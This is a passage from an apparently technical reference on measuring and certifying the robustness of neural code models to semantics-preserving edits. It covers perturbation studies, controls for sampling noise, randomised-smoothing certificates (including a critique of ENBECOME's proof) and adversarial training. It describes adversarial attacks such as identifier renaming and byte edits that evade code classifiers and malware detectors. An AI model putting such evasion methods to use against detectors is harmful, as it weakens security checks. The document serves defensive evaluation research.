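A near-exhaustive experiment shows roughly how rare damaging edits can be. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, altered each token of the prompts in CWEval, a benchmark that tests generated code for both function and security. They tried 18 changes to each token: six to a single character, six to three characters, and six that replaced the token with a similar one. The prompts average 100 to 146 tokens, which gives roughly 1,800 to 2,600 altered versions per prompt.

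Only a few of the 18 alterations had an effect at most of the token positions where security changed. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in a description led DeepSeek-Coder-33B to leave out a check that stops an archive from writing files outside its folder. Five random draws would probably miss that change. Some replacements may alter a prompt's meaning, so not every change in outcome is a robustness failure.

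The average failure rate over random edits can look low even when nearly every input fails under at least one edit. In *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs*, Ackerman, Ibraheem and colleagues (2025) studied a system that translates COBOL code into Java. They made nine edited variants of each of 22 passages and checked whether any of 12 quality measures changed. A random edit changed at least one measure about 29% of the time.

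The paper lists individual rates for seven of the passages, each of which had one to three variants that changed a measure. On average, only 25% of these passages' variants changed a measure, but a worst-of-nine score would count none of the seven passages as stable. A change in a quality measure is not always a failure, since one edit mostly turned translations that a Java parser rejected into ones it accepted.

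### Repeated runs of the unedited prompt

Many language models choose their tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly they favour the most probable ones. The same prompt can therefore yield a correct program on one run and a faulty one on the next. According to *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), Ouyang and colleagues did the first systematic study of this variation in code generation and found that ChatGPT's programs for the same request differed in correctness, style and complexity.

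Because a model's outputs are sampled randomly, it can look fragile even when edits have no effect on it. Suppose a model solves a task on 90% of runs, whichever version of the prompt it receives. It would solve all five edited versions 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time, so its Robust Pass would be 59% and its Robust Drop 34%. Its Robust Relative would be 47%, because it would solve the unedited prompt but fail at least one edited version 37% of the time, and fail the unedited prompt but solve at least one edited version 10% of the time.

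Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by using greedy decoding. Greedy output is highly repeatable when the evaluator runs the model locally. Sternfeld and colleagues generated three programs from each unedited prompt at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), and the three programs got different test results in only 2 of 324 cases. The researchers attributed these to rounding differences on the graphics processor. Noise of this size could not explain ReCode's losses.

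Hosted models and longer tasks are less predictable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus of 60,000 runs of agents, which carry out a task in many steps. Scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three hosted models on calling software tools. Results varied much less between repeated runs of the same prompts than between runs of edited prompts. The standard deviation of the differences between repeated runs was 0.28, 0.91 and 1.1 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the typical variation under meaning-preserving edits was about 58 times the variation between repeated runs. Of two models from the same provider, the larger varied more between repeated runs but less under edits. A model's stability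 on repeated runs is therefore a poor guide to its stability under edits, so an evaluator has to measure both.

Any model with random output needs a control in which the unedited prompt is run as many times as the edited ones and scored the same way. If p is the model's success rate on an unedited task, the baseline for s runs is the average of p^s over all tasks. Suppose the model passes all five unedited runs on 59% of tasks and all five edited runs on 52%. The edits then account for a loss of 7 percentage points. Comparing 52% with a single-run pass rate of 90% would suggest a loss of 38 points.

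The average pass rate is not enough to calculate this baseline. A model that solves each task on 90% of runs has a five-run baseline of 59%. If a model instead always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its baseline is 90%. Both models have a pass@1 of 90%, so distinguishing them requires running each task several times.

Several studies use or recommend repeated runs of this kind. *Code Roulette* (2025) generates several independent programs from each unedited prompt as a reference for measuring the effect of edits. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) suggests repeating an evaluation on fixed inputs to estimate the noise. *The Illusion of Safety* generates three solutions per model and task to check whether security flaws recur.

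If a model's output varies between runs, one could also replace the all-or-nothing score with the lowest success rate over the permitted versions. A model that succeeds 90% of the time on every version would then correctly score 90%. Estimating this minimum from few runs introduces a different error, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. With five versions, ten runs of each and a true success rate of 90% throughout, the lowest observed rate would average about 78%. Five batches of ten runs on the unedited prompt would give the same average, so a control with the same number of runs also reveals this bias.

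Repeated runs on the unedited input separate the effect of editing from chance, but they can't show that one kind of edit is especially harmful. That requires a second control, a neutral edit that changes about as much text. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on medical questions. Changing the patient's gender altered a model's answer in 14.9% of 919 cases, and paraphrasing a sentence altered it in 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% by itself is not evidence of gender bias.

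Yang and colleagues then applied the same control to an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and to writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. An evaluator who suspects that misleading variable names confuse a code model should likewise compare them with neutral names that change the same number of tokens.

### Confidence bounds for code models

A worst-of-s score has sampling error from both the tasks and the edits. Wang and colleagues give confidence intervals for the agreement between their annotators but not for the robustness scores. For the 12.8% Robust Pass on HumanEval docstrings, the usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points from the choice of tasks alone.

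Aditi calculated intervals of this kind for the hardware programs. To allow for dependence between assignments in the same program, Aditi resampled whole programs 10,000 times and recalculated the change in accuracy each time. Under one kind of edit, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lost 11.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 21.3. The intervals for the other five comparisons included zero. These intervals describe average accuracy under the edits that Aditi applied, so they do not bound the effect of any other edit.

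An evaluator can also bound each task's failure rate under random edits. *CC-Cert* (2021) discusses this approach for image classifiers, using the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method for estimating a probability from a count. An image counts towards the score if the upper limit of its interval is below a chosen threshold. When no failure occurs in n draws, this limit is a constant divided by n. *CC-Cert* notes that a threshold of 0.01% therefore needs at least 10,000 draws. At 95% confidence the constant is about 3, so that threshold needs about 30,000 draws.

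The same calculation would work for ReCode, but five draws per edit are too few for it to be useful. Even if the model passed a task on all five draws, the upper limit on its failure rate for that edit would be 45%, so no task could meet a threshold of 10% or 1%. Meeting the 10% threshold would take 29 draws without a failure, and meeting the 1% threshold would take 299. The evaluator would also have to allow for the number of tasks, because with 164 separate bounds at 95% confidence, up to about eight could be wrong on average.

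*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) uses sampling to bound the worst case for models that classify code. Its method uses a smoothed model, which answers by majority vote over many randomly altered copies of its input. The method calculates lower and upper limits on how often the smoothed model chooses the correct label from a sample of these votes. It then derives how many identifiers an attacker could rename without changing the majority.

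Both methods draw random versions of a program, but for different purposes. ReCode uses them to test a sample of the possible edits, and the rest remain untested. The smoothed model uses them to produce its answer, and a mathematical argument covers every renaming up to the calculated number, including untested ones. This result applies only to the smoothed model, and it holds with a stated probability because the limits come from a sample. The method also needs a fixed set of labels to vote on, so it does not carry over directly to ReCode's tasks, where two correct programs rarely have the same text.

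## Can robustness be guaranteed from below?

A certificate has to cover every permitted edit, including those that no search or random draw has tried. One way to get a certificate is to analyse the arithmetic inside the network. Another is to replace the model with a smoothed one, whose votes can change only by a limited amount when someone edits a few parts of the program.

### Solvers and layer-by-layer bounds

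A solver treats the network as a system of equations and looks for a permitted input that gets the wrong label. If it proves that none exists, the model is robust on that program. Many networks contain units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative number with zero. Each of these units doubles the number of cases, so a network with 30 of them has up to a billion. Solvers can rule out many cases at once, but large code models have many thousands of units.

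Layer-by-layer methods avoid the separate cases by giving up exactness. The simplest, interval bound propagation, starts with the lowest and highest possible values of each input number, then computes the range of every number in each later layer, up to the output. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other label, the model is robust on that input.

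Interval arithmetic often gives ranges that are much too wide. Suppose two units hold the same number x, which lies between 0 and 1, and a unit in the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1 because it treats the two numbers as independent. This excess can build up over many layers until the ranges of the labels' scores overlap, and the check then can't prove that the model is robust.

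Renaming makes the problem worse. To cover 5,000 candidate names for `total`, the ranges must contain all 5,000 embedding vectors, so they also contain a vast number of vectors that belong to no name. The ranges also let the three occurrences of `total` vary separately, although they must share the same name. Insertions are harder still, because they change the program's length and move every later token. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) mentions an earlier method that can certify rules for inserting and deleting text, but that method is feasible only for small sets of rules and works only on LSTMs.

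The other obstacle is practical. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of certified robustness, explain that certification methods require changes to training, restrict the choice of network design, and use a lot of time and memory because they carry bounds through every layer. According to Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, interval methods are already hard to scale to BERT, the 2018 language model whose design CodeBERT largely follows. Current code models are far larger than BERT.

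### Voting over altered copies

Randomised smoothing, the technique behind smoothed models, requires only running the original model (the base model) on altered copies of an input and counting its answers as votes. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) developed a version for images that keeps a few randomly chosen pixels in each copy and replaces the rest with a symbol that means "no information".

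The same idea can work for names in code. Suppose each copy of `countBetween` keeps one of its six names and replaces the other five with placeholders. An attacker renames `total` to `buffer`. A copy that keeps `low` contains neither `total` nor `buffer`, so it is identical to the corresponding copy of the unedited function, and the base model gives both the same label. Only the copies that keep the renamed variable can differ. They make up a sixth of all copies, so this renaming can change at most a sixth of the votes.

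In general, let a program have h identifiers, of which each copy keeps k. If an attacker changes r identifiers, the share of copies that keep at least one changed identifier is

Δ = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k).

Let p(x) be the share of all possible copies of x that the base model labels correctly. At worst, the model was right on every affected copy before the change and is wrong on all of them afterwards, so the edited program x′ satisfies

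p(x′) ≥ p(x) − Δ.

If p(x) − Δ is above one half, the correct label keeps its majority no matter which r identifiers the attacker renames or what the new names are.

There are usually too many possible copies to run, so p(x) has to be estimated from a sample. The evaluator calculates a lower limit with the Clopper-Pearson method and uses it in place of p(x). The certificate then has a small probability α of being wrong. A deployed smoothed model also votes over a sample, whose majority may occasionally differ from that of the full set of copies. Levine and Feizi therefore allow for this error separately and let the model abstain when the vote is too close.

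They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each. With 45 pixels kept per copy, the smoothed model was about 97% accurate, and at least half of the test images had a certificate against any change to 8 pixels. By the formula above, such a change affects about 38% of the copies, so the correct label needs more than 88% of the votes. With only 5 pixels kept, the same change would affect far fewer copies, but accuracy was only about 32%. Every smoothing method involves this compromise, because hiding more of the input limits the attacker but also gives the model less information.

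### ENBECOME

ENBECOME, the method from the March 2026 preprint *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, applies smoothing to models that classify code. It requires no retraining and no access to the model's parameters, and it works in five steps.

1. For each copy, choose at random which identifiers to alter.
2. Insert, replace or delete random characters in those identifiers. `env` may become `enQ` or `nv`, for example. A setting called the perturbation rate controls the expected share of characters to change.
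3. Run the model on N copies (100 by default) and return the most frequent label.
4. If this label is correct, calculate a lower and an upper limit for p, the probability that the model labels a random copy correctly.
5. Find the largest number r of changed identifiers for which the limits appear to guarantee a majority. This is the certified radius.

If the model labels n of the N copies correctly, the limits are

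p_low = Beta(α; n, N − n + 1) and p_high = Beta(1 − α; n, N − n + 1),

where Beta(u; a, b) is the value that a beta distribution with parameters a and b falls below with probability u. The default α is 0.001. ENBECOME certifies a radius of r if

p_low − Δ × p_high > 0.5,

with the same Δ as before. The preprint first describes k as the number of identifiers to alter, but its proof treats k as the number left unaltered, and the calculations below do the same.

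Suppose a program has ten identifiers and each copy leaves one of them unchanged. Then Δ is r/10. If the model labels 90 of 100 copies correctly, p_low is 0.775 and p_high is 0.964.

| Identifiers changed (r) | Δ | p_low − Δ × p_high | Above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.679 | yes |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.582 | yes |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.486 | no |

The certified radius is 2. If the model labelled all 100 copies correctly, p_low would be 0.933 and the radius would be 4. Even then, the guarantee would not cover an attacker who renamed half of the program's identifiers.

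The preprint reports these average radii:

| Task | Average identifiers per program | Average certified radius | Average share of identifiers certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 6.55 | 1.63 | 29% |
| Clone detection | 8.20 | 2.39 | 31% |

The last column is the average of each program's share, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the two averages. In a separate comparison of five models on defect detection, the average radius ranged from 1.02 for CodeLlama to 1.85 for CodeBERT.

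The abstract describes changes to no more than 1.63 identifiers as provably ineffective, but 1.63 is an average and doesn't guarantee anything about a particular program. If ten programs have an average radius of 2, each could have a radius of 2, or two could have a radius of 10 and the other eight a radius of 0. Certified accuracy for two renamings would be 100% in the first case and 20% in the second. The definition also doesn't specify what radius a misclassified program gets. This matters for defect detection, where the smoothed model misclassifies about 38% of programs. Reporting certified accuracy for one renaming, two renamings and so on would avoid both problems.

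ENBECOME also did well against actual attacks. For CodeBERT on defect detection, the average success rate of MHM, ALERT and CODA fell from 42.43% to 9.74%. The abstract gives an accuracy drop of 0.29%, but the results table shows a rise of 0.29 percentage points, from 61.86% to 62.15%. On clone detection, the average success rate fell from 21.51% to 1.33% with no change in accuracy. Using 1,000 copies instead of 100 did not improve the results further. ENBECOME took 0.7 seconds per program for defect detection and 1.5 seconds for clone detection, while two defences that retrain the model took less than 0.02 seconds.

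### Problems with ENBECOME's proof

The radii reported in the March 2026 version of the preprint are not valid certificates, according to this reference's own analysis below.

The proof correctly starts from the fact that when an attacker changes some identifiers, the correct label can lose votes only on copies that keep a changed identifier and that the model labelled correctly before. It then takes p × Δ, the product of the two separate probabilities, as an upper bound on the share of such copies. That bound would hold if the model's accuracy on a copy did not depend on which identifiers the copy keeps. But models rely on some names much more than on others, and an attacker will look for those names, so the share can exceed p × Δ.

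For example, a program might have ten identifiers, with each copy of the program keeping only one. A model that depends heavily on one identifier might be right on every copy that keeps it and on 53.3% of the other copies.

| Identifier kept | Share of copies | Correct votes before renaming | Correct votes after renaming the decisive identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decisive one | 10% | 10% | 0% |
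| One of the other nine | 90% | 48% | 48% |
| Total | 100% | 58% | 48% |

With p = 0.58 and Δ = 0.1, ENBECOME's condition gives 0.58 − 0.058 = 0.522, so it certifies a radius of 1. But renaming the decisive identifier can cut the correct vote to 48%, and the wrong label then wins in a two-label task. The bound from Levine and Feizi subtracts all of Δ and gives 0.48, so it correctly does not certify this radius. Allowing for sampling error does not prevent the mistake. With 10,000 copies and 58% correct votes, the limits are about 0.565 and 0.595, and ENBECOME's condition gives 0.505, which still certifies the radius.

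The faulty step has little effect when the vote is nearly unanimous, because p_high is then close to 1. For ten identifiers and 100 copies, both formulas give a radius of 4 when all 100 votes are correct and 2 when 90 are. When 75 are correct, ENBECOME's formula gives 1 and Levine and Feizi's gives 0.

Zeng and colleagues use a similar formula to certify text classifiers by masking random words. Their theorem, which is correct, multiplies Δ by b, the probability that the model labels a copy correctly given that the copy keeps at least one changed word. This probability depends on which words the attacker changes, so a valid certificate needs its highest value over all choices. Zeng and colleagues instead estimate b by choosing the changed words at random and averaging. They find that this average is almost equal to p, and use p in place of b.

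The average can hide a model's dependence on a single word. In the example above, b is 1.0 for the decisive identifier and 0.533 for each of the other nine, so the average is (1.0 + 9 × 0.533)/10 = 0.58, which is exactly p. When each copy keeps one word and the attacker changes one, the average always equals p, however strong that dependence is. Zeng and colleagues report certificates against changes to any 5 words for more than half of their news texts, but those certificates rest on this approximation. *MaskPure* (2024), a related defence for text classifiers, makes the same approximation. ENBECOME's proof presents the product as a proven upper limit rather than an approximation.

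Even with the correct formula, ENBECOME has a more serious problem. The proof assumes that any identifier a copy doesn't keep is removed entirely, as if replaced by a placeholder, but ENBECOME changes only some of its characters. If an attacker renames `total` to `found`, copies of the renamed program may contain `fouQnd` where copies of the original contain `totQal`. The base model may therefore label the copies differently even when neither keeps the renamed variable intact.

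A base model could label a function "searching" if any variable name contains `fo` or `nd`, and "counting" otherwise. If the perturbation rate is low enough that each altered name has one changed character, nearly every copy of `countBetween` gets the label "counting". If all 100 votes agree and each copy leaves one of the six identifiers unaltered, ENBECOME reports a radius of 2, which certifies that renaming up to two identifiers will not change the label. But renaming only `total` to `found` changes every vote to "searching", because a single changed character cannot remove both `fo` and `nd`.

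The reported averages may also be too high by up to one identifier. The preprint's algorithm increases r until the condition fails, then returns that r and guarantees robustness to changes in fewer than r identifiers. The preprint's theorem, however, guarantees robustness to changes in r identifiers. If the averages use the first value that fails, they count one more identifier than the formula covers.

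The method could be made to give a real certificate against renaming, but it would have to replace the altered identifiers completely, for example with `ID1`, `ID2` and so on in order of first appearance, and subtract all of Δ from p_low. The base model would then have to classify programs with most of their names missing, so it would probably need training on such programs, as in the method of Levine and Feizi, and might still lose accuracy. The attack success rates on ENBECOME do not depend on the proof, but they measure only how the smoothed model handled the attacks in the experiment.

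### RS-Del and edit distance

For malware detection, Huang and colleagues developed a method with a sound proof, RS-Del. It smooths MalConv, a detector that reads a compiled program as a sequence of bytes. To make each copy of the program, RS-Del deletes each byte independently with probability p_del. It certifies the program against any combination of inserted, deleted and replaced bytes, up to r in total.

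Random deletions alone are enough to protect against replaced and inserted bytes as well as deleted ones. If an attacker replaces r bytes, all of them are deleted from a given copy with probability p_del^r, and what remains could equally have come from the original program. With probability 1 − p_del^r, at least one replaced byte survives, and in the worst case none of these copies is classified correctly. If an attacker inserts bytes, copies from which all the inserted bytes are deleted could also have come from the original. The full proof covers mixtures of replacements, insertions and deletions by comparing the original and edited programs with the longest sequence of bytes they share.

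Let μ be the lower limit for the share of votes that go to the predicted label. With two labels that the model treats equally, the label keeps its majority if μ − (1 − p_del^r) is at least one half. Solving for r gives the certified radius,

r = log(1.5 − μ) / log(p_del), rounded down.

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, a unanimous vote gives a radius of 138 bytes and a 90% vote gives 101. The deletion rate therefore sets a maximum radius, however strongly the votes agree. The table shows this maximum alongside the results on Sleipnir2, a dataset of Windows programs.

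| Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) | Highest possible radius (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 98.9% | none | none |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The median is close to the ceiling in every row, so the votes must have been nearly unanimous for at least half of the programs. A better detector could hardly raise the median at these settings. Raising it further would take a higher deletion rate, and a rate of 99.9% already lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points. The loss of accuracy also depends on the data. On VTFeed, another collection of Windows programs, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9% at a deletion rate of 99%.

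RS-Del reached a certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 bytes, using on the order of a thousand model runs per program. Checking every version within that distance would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs. The radius is small compared with the programs, with a median of about 0.06% of the file size at a deletion rate of 99.5%. But a small edit can be enough to evade detection. Huang and colleagues ran a set of rules for YARA, a widely used malware scanner, on a sample of programs and found that in 83% of matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule.

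Real attacks often make far more changes than the certificate covers. Huang and colleagues tried six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, and four of them produced programs well outside the certified distance. Even so, four of the six attacks succeeded less often against RS-Del than against the unsmoothed detector.

RS-Del could certify a source-code classifier by deleting tokens instead of bytes, but its radius would count every occurrence of a renamed variable as a separate edit. A certificate that counts identifiers, as ENBECOME's is meant to, would treat the renaming as one edit. Huang and colleagues also allow edits to larger units, such as whole machine instructions, which can make the certificate tighter.

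Small edits can also change a program's behaviour. A certificate for one token edit on `countBetween` would guarantee that the model gives the same answer after `v < high` becomes `v > high`. This would be a fault in a defect detector, which ought to detect the bug that the edit introduces. Huang and colleagues point to the same problem in natural language, where "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" are each one word away from "He likes cat". The problem matters less in malware detection, because mistaking a harmless version of a malicious program for malware is usually a minor error.

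### What a certificate covers

Smoothing certifies only the smoothed model, so even a repaired version of ENBECOME would leave an ordinary copy of CodeBERT as fragile as before. To bound robust accuracy from below with a certificate and from above with an attack, an evaluator has to run the attack on the smoothed model. Otherwise the two bounds describe different models, and the robust accuracy of either model could lie outside them.

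The certificate also covers only specified kinds of edits, so attackers can choose a kind it leaves out. A certificate for two renamings does not cover one renaming combined with an inserted line of dead code. Cullen and colleagues similarly note that, for images, a certificate against small changes to pixel values is unlikely to cover a rotation.

The probability of error applies to each input separately. Zeng and colleagues used α = 0.05 on 1,000 test texts from each dataset, so on average up to about 50 certificates per dataset could be wrong from sampling error alone.

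Cullen and colleagues argue that certification does not yet imply security. A certificate guarantees that the model's answer stays the same for all inputs within some distance of a given input, but not that the answer is correct. They give the example of a classifier that assigns the same label to every input with a probability of 0.75, which would be certified for every input despite being useless.

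The objection applies even to accurate models, because an attacker may submit an already edited program. If the edits move malware far enough into the region that the detector classifies as harmless, the detector can issue a valid certificate for that label. A certificate therefore does not show whether someone has tampered with the input. Cullen and colleagues add that published certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. Their main worry is that the word "guarantee" will lead organisations to neglect other protections.

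They also consider the reply that a certificate improves security even if its protection is incomplete. They accept that partial protection has value, but answer that a false sense of security could outweigh it. Another reply is that certification methods are currently meant for specialists who understand their limits. They answer that people without technical training will also rely on the results.

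The objection is weaker when certificates are used to measure robustness. In a test set, the evaluator knows the correct labels and can start from unedited programs. Certified accuracy counts a program only if the model's answer is correct. If RS-Del certifies a malicious program at 128 bytes, an attacker who starts from that program and changes at most 128 bytes cannot change the smoothed model's answer, except with the stated small probability of error. A deployed detector, however, receives only the edited file, which does not show how many bytes the attacker changed or whether the original would have been certified.

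## Does a higher score after adversarial training mean a more robust model?

Adversarial training trains the model on the most damaging edited programs that an attack can find. This changes the model itself, whereas smoothing only changes how the model's answers are combined. The score under that attack usually rises afterwards, either because fewer programs have an edited version that the model gets wrong or because the attack has become worse at finding the ones that exist.

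### Training on the worst version found

Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make its average error on the training programs as small as possible. Adversarial training uses each program's largest error over its permitted set instead:

minimise over θ: (1/N) · Σ max { L(f_θ(x′), yᵢ) : x′ ∈ P(xᵢ) },

where L is the model's error. Training alternates between two steps. An attack looks for the version of each program with the largest error under the current parameters, and the training algorithm then changes the parameters to reduce the error on that version. Afterwards a different version may be the worst, so the attack has to run again.

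A variant that needs less compute runs the attack once, on the original model, and adds the adversarial examples it finds to the training data. These examples stay the same while the model changes. Papers often call this adversarial training too.

The exact maximum is out of reach for the same reason that exact robust accuracy is. The attack tries only some versions, so the error that training reduces is never larger than the true worst error and may be much smaller. If the attack never tries a certain failing version, training does not correct it, and an evaluation with the same attack does not count it. Since an estimate equals robust accuracy plus the share of inputs whose failures the attack missed,

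change in estimate = change in robust accuracy + change in the share missed.

Only the first term is an improvement in the model.

### CARROT's training results

*Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models*, which introduced CARROT, shows how large the second term can be. The researchers trained ASTNN, the classifier that reads a program's syntax tree, against MHM, the attack that proposes random renamings.

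| Attack on ASTNN | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| MHM | 8.0% | 76.3% |
| CARROT's renaming attack | 0.8% | 6.3% |

Both attacks rename identifiers. If both may use the same names, each of the four scores is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy against the same set of renamings. Robust accuracy after training is then at most 6.3%, so MHM missed failures on at least 70% of the programs, compared with at most 8% before training. Of the 68.3 percentage points that ASTNN gained under MHM, at most 6.3 reflect higher robust accuracy, and at least 62 come from failures that MHM no longer finds.

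A likely explanation is that the model learned from MHM's examples to tolerate the kind of names that random draws produce, while CARROT uses the gradient to find the few names that still cause errors. The training still helped, because an attacker limited to MHM would now succeed far less often. But someone who saw only the first row would think the model withstands renaming on three quarters of programs.

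Training against one kind of edit gave little protection against other kinds either. The researchers also trained an LSTM, which reads the program as a sequence of tokens, against the insertion of dead code.

| Attack on the LSTM | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Dead-code insertion | 20.1% | 53.8% |
| Renaming | 7.9% | 9.3% |

The two attacks allow different edits, so the 9.3% does not contradict the 53.8%, and the LSTM may really have become more robust to dead code. However, its robust accuracy is still at most 9.3% against an attacker who can choose either edit. Training on inserted lines encourages the model to ignore them, but not to rely less on the variable names in the rest of the program, because those names remain as informative as before.

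A model trained on single edits may score well against one edit without being robust to five in a row. Training on longer sequences, for example with the k-adversary, takes far more computation because the number of sequences grows so quickly with k, the number of edits.

How well training on single edits protects a model against longer sequences depends on why those sequences succeed. Some contain one edit that would succeed alone, and training on single edits can deal with those. Others work only in combination, like the earlier renamings of `low` to `start` and `high` to `end`. Each renaming is harmless alone, so training on single edits may not protect the model against the pair. An evaluator can tell which case is more common by attacking the trained model at several values of k and comparing it with a model trained on longer sequences.

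### Type prediction with the option to abstain

Bielik and Vechev trained their type-prediction models with a simpler search. For each prediction in the training data, it tries 20 random combinations of edits. Each combination changes its own randomly drawn share of the program's positions. The evaluation uses the same kind of random search with 1,300 combinations.

The data came from 3,000 popular JavaScript and TypeScript programs. A third of these were for testing and contained about 121,000 types to predict. The "full method" in the table adds two other techniques to adversarial training. The models in all three columns had to make a prediction every time.

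| Network | Robustness, ordinary training | Robustness, adversarial training | Robustness, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.9% | 51.9% | – |
| DeepTyper | 52.4% | 55.1% | – |
| GCN | 49.1% | 49.3% | – |
| GNT | 47.4% | 50.0% | 62.3% |
| GGNN | 52.1% | 57.9% | 67.0% |

Adversarial training alone helped only a little. The first two columns give medians over three training runs, and for GCN and DeepTyper the gain is at most about the standard deviation between runs. All five networks also lost 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on unedited programs. Bielik and Vechev attribute the small gains to the length of the input, since a network that reads hundreds of lines for every prediction can be disturbed by an edit to any of them.

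One of the added techniques therefore reduces the network's input. It represents the program as a graph and uses gradients to measure how much each part matters for a prediction. It then keeps as few connections as possible while leaving a path from every important part to the place where the type is needed. For example, the network needs only the function's name and the fact that it has two arguments to predict what `parseInt(hex, radix)` returns. The method then applies adversarial training to the smaller graph and repeats both steps until the graph stops shrinking.

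The other technique is abstention. The model gets an extra label, "abstain", and its error on an example becomes

−log(o · p + a),

where p is the probability of the correct type, a is the probability of abstaining, and o is a weight. Suppose that p is 0.3 and a is 0.6. With o = 1 the error is 0.11, compared with 1.20 if abstaining earned no credit. Training starts with a high weight, which encourages the model to answer, and gradually lowers it so that the model learns to abstain on difficult cases.

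Bielik and Vechev then used several models in sequence. The first predicts types only where it is confident, and those types are written into the program for the next model to use. With seven such models, GNT made predictions for about 30% of the cases, while a single model would have covered only 17% to 20%. For the last column of the table, they added a final model that must make a prediction for every remaining case. GGNN's accuracy on unedited programs was then 87.7%, one point higher than after ordinary training, but GNT's was 86.6%, down from 89.3%.

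The 99.98% robustness mentioned earlier is for the version of GNT that may abstain, and much of that score comes from abstaining. This model predicted 29.3% of the types correctly on unedited programs, and 90% of those predictions stayed correct under every edit tried. It was therefore right on every version for about 26% of all cases, compared with 47.4% for GNT after ordinary training. For GGNN, the figures are 23% with abstention and 52.1% after ordinary training. The abstaining models give almost no wrong answers, which is valuable if a wrong type does more harm than a missing one, but they also give fewer answers that stay correct under every edit.

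Bielik and Vechev strengthened their evaluation by attacking each trained model afresh, searching much longer than in training, and reporting accuracy as well. But they used the same random search and the same kinds of edit in both training and evaluation, and the ASTNN result shows how far a guided attack can lower the score of a model trained against a random attack.

However, part of the gain from the smaller graphs does not depend on the search. If no path leads from a variable to the place where the model makes its prediction, no renaming of that variable can change the prediction.

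### What a fair comparison needs

A before-and-after comparison has to include attacks that were not used in training. To test whether a model withstands renaming, it is enough to use a different renaming search from the one used in training, as the CARROT study did with ASTNN. A claim about semantics-preserving edits in general also requires testing kinds of edit that were not used in training.

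The evaluator also has to rerun the attacks on the new model instead of reusing the adversarial examples that fooled the old one. The old model scores 0% on those examples, so almost any change to it will raise the score. Suppose the old and new models each fail on three of the 30,000 permitted versions of every program, and the failures are unrelated. If the evaluator tests both models on one version of each program that fooled the old model, the score rises from 0% to 99.99%, although both models have a robust accuracy of zero.

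A useful control is to retrain the model on ordinary data from a different random starting point and test it on the same stored examples. Any gain this model also shows is not due to adversarial training. Stored examples are still worth trying on the adversarially trained model, but passing them all is weak evidence that it is robust.

The search budget must be the same before and after training, and large enough to find the trained model's failures. Suppose training reduces the share of each program's versions that fail from 1% to 0.1%. A random search of 1,000 versions per program would find a failure for practically every program before training and for about 63% of them afterwards, so the score would rise from about 0% to 37%. With 10,000 versions, it would be close to 0% both times. Failures would be ten times rarer, which matters for everyday use and for attackers with few queries,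 but robust accuracy would be unchanged because every program would still have a failing version. Reporting the score at several search budgets would reveal this.

Adversarial training may also push the model's output probabilities towards 0 and 1, which can stall a guided attack. The evaluator should therefore also run a random search, or an attack that uses edits found by attacking another model.

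A paper should report accuracy on unedited code alongside the robustness score, especially if that score is an attack success rate. A model with 90% accuracy and an attack success rate of 50% has an estimated robust accuracy of 45%. If adversarial training lowers the attack success rate to 30% but also lowers accuracy to 60%, estimated robust accuracy falls to 42%, even though the drop in attack success rate looks like a large improvement.

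### Defences from 2025 and 2026

*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, the September 2026 paper on the attack Strike, comes close to meeting these conditions. It fine-tunes models for clone detection, vulnerability detection and code summarization on the original training data plus examples from one attack, then tests them on examples from each of the attacks. The fine-tuning caused no noticeable loss of performance on unedited code. For vulnerability detection, the models trained on Strike's examples did best against every attack, by a clear margin. The gains were smaller for summarization.

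A weakness of this evaluation is that it used fixed sets of test examples, so no attack could adapt to the fine-tuned models. The paper notes that the test measures performance on these sets, not robustness over the full test distribution. Strike's advantage may also come from its range of edits, since a model trained on its examples has already seen the kinds of edit that a pure renaming attack uses. The LSTM result suggests that this matters a great deal.

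*Vulnerable Code Search* (August 2026) tests a defence for code-search models against attackers who edit code to make it look more relevant to a query. The researchers fine-tuned one version of CodeT5+ only for robustness and another with ordinary search data mixed in. They tested both versions on programs not used in training, with two attacks they describe as static, one prepared with the original CodeT5+ and the other with a different model, OASIS.

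After the robustness-only training, both attacks made the edited code look less relevant instead of more. The mixed version kept its search performance high and resisted the attacks better than before. Since the attacks were aimed at other models, these results show that old adversarial examples have stopped working. They don't show how well the fine-tuned CodeT5+ would resist an attack that uses that model's gradients.

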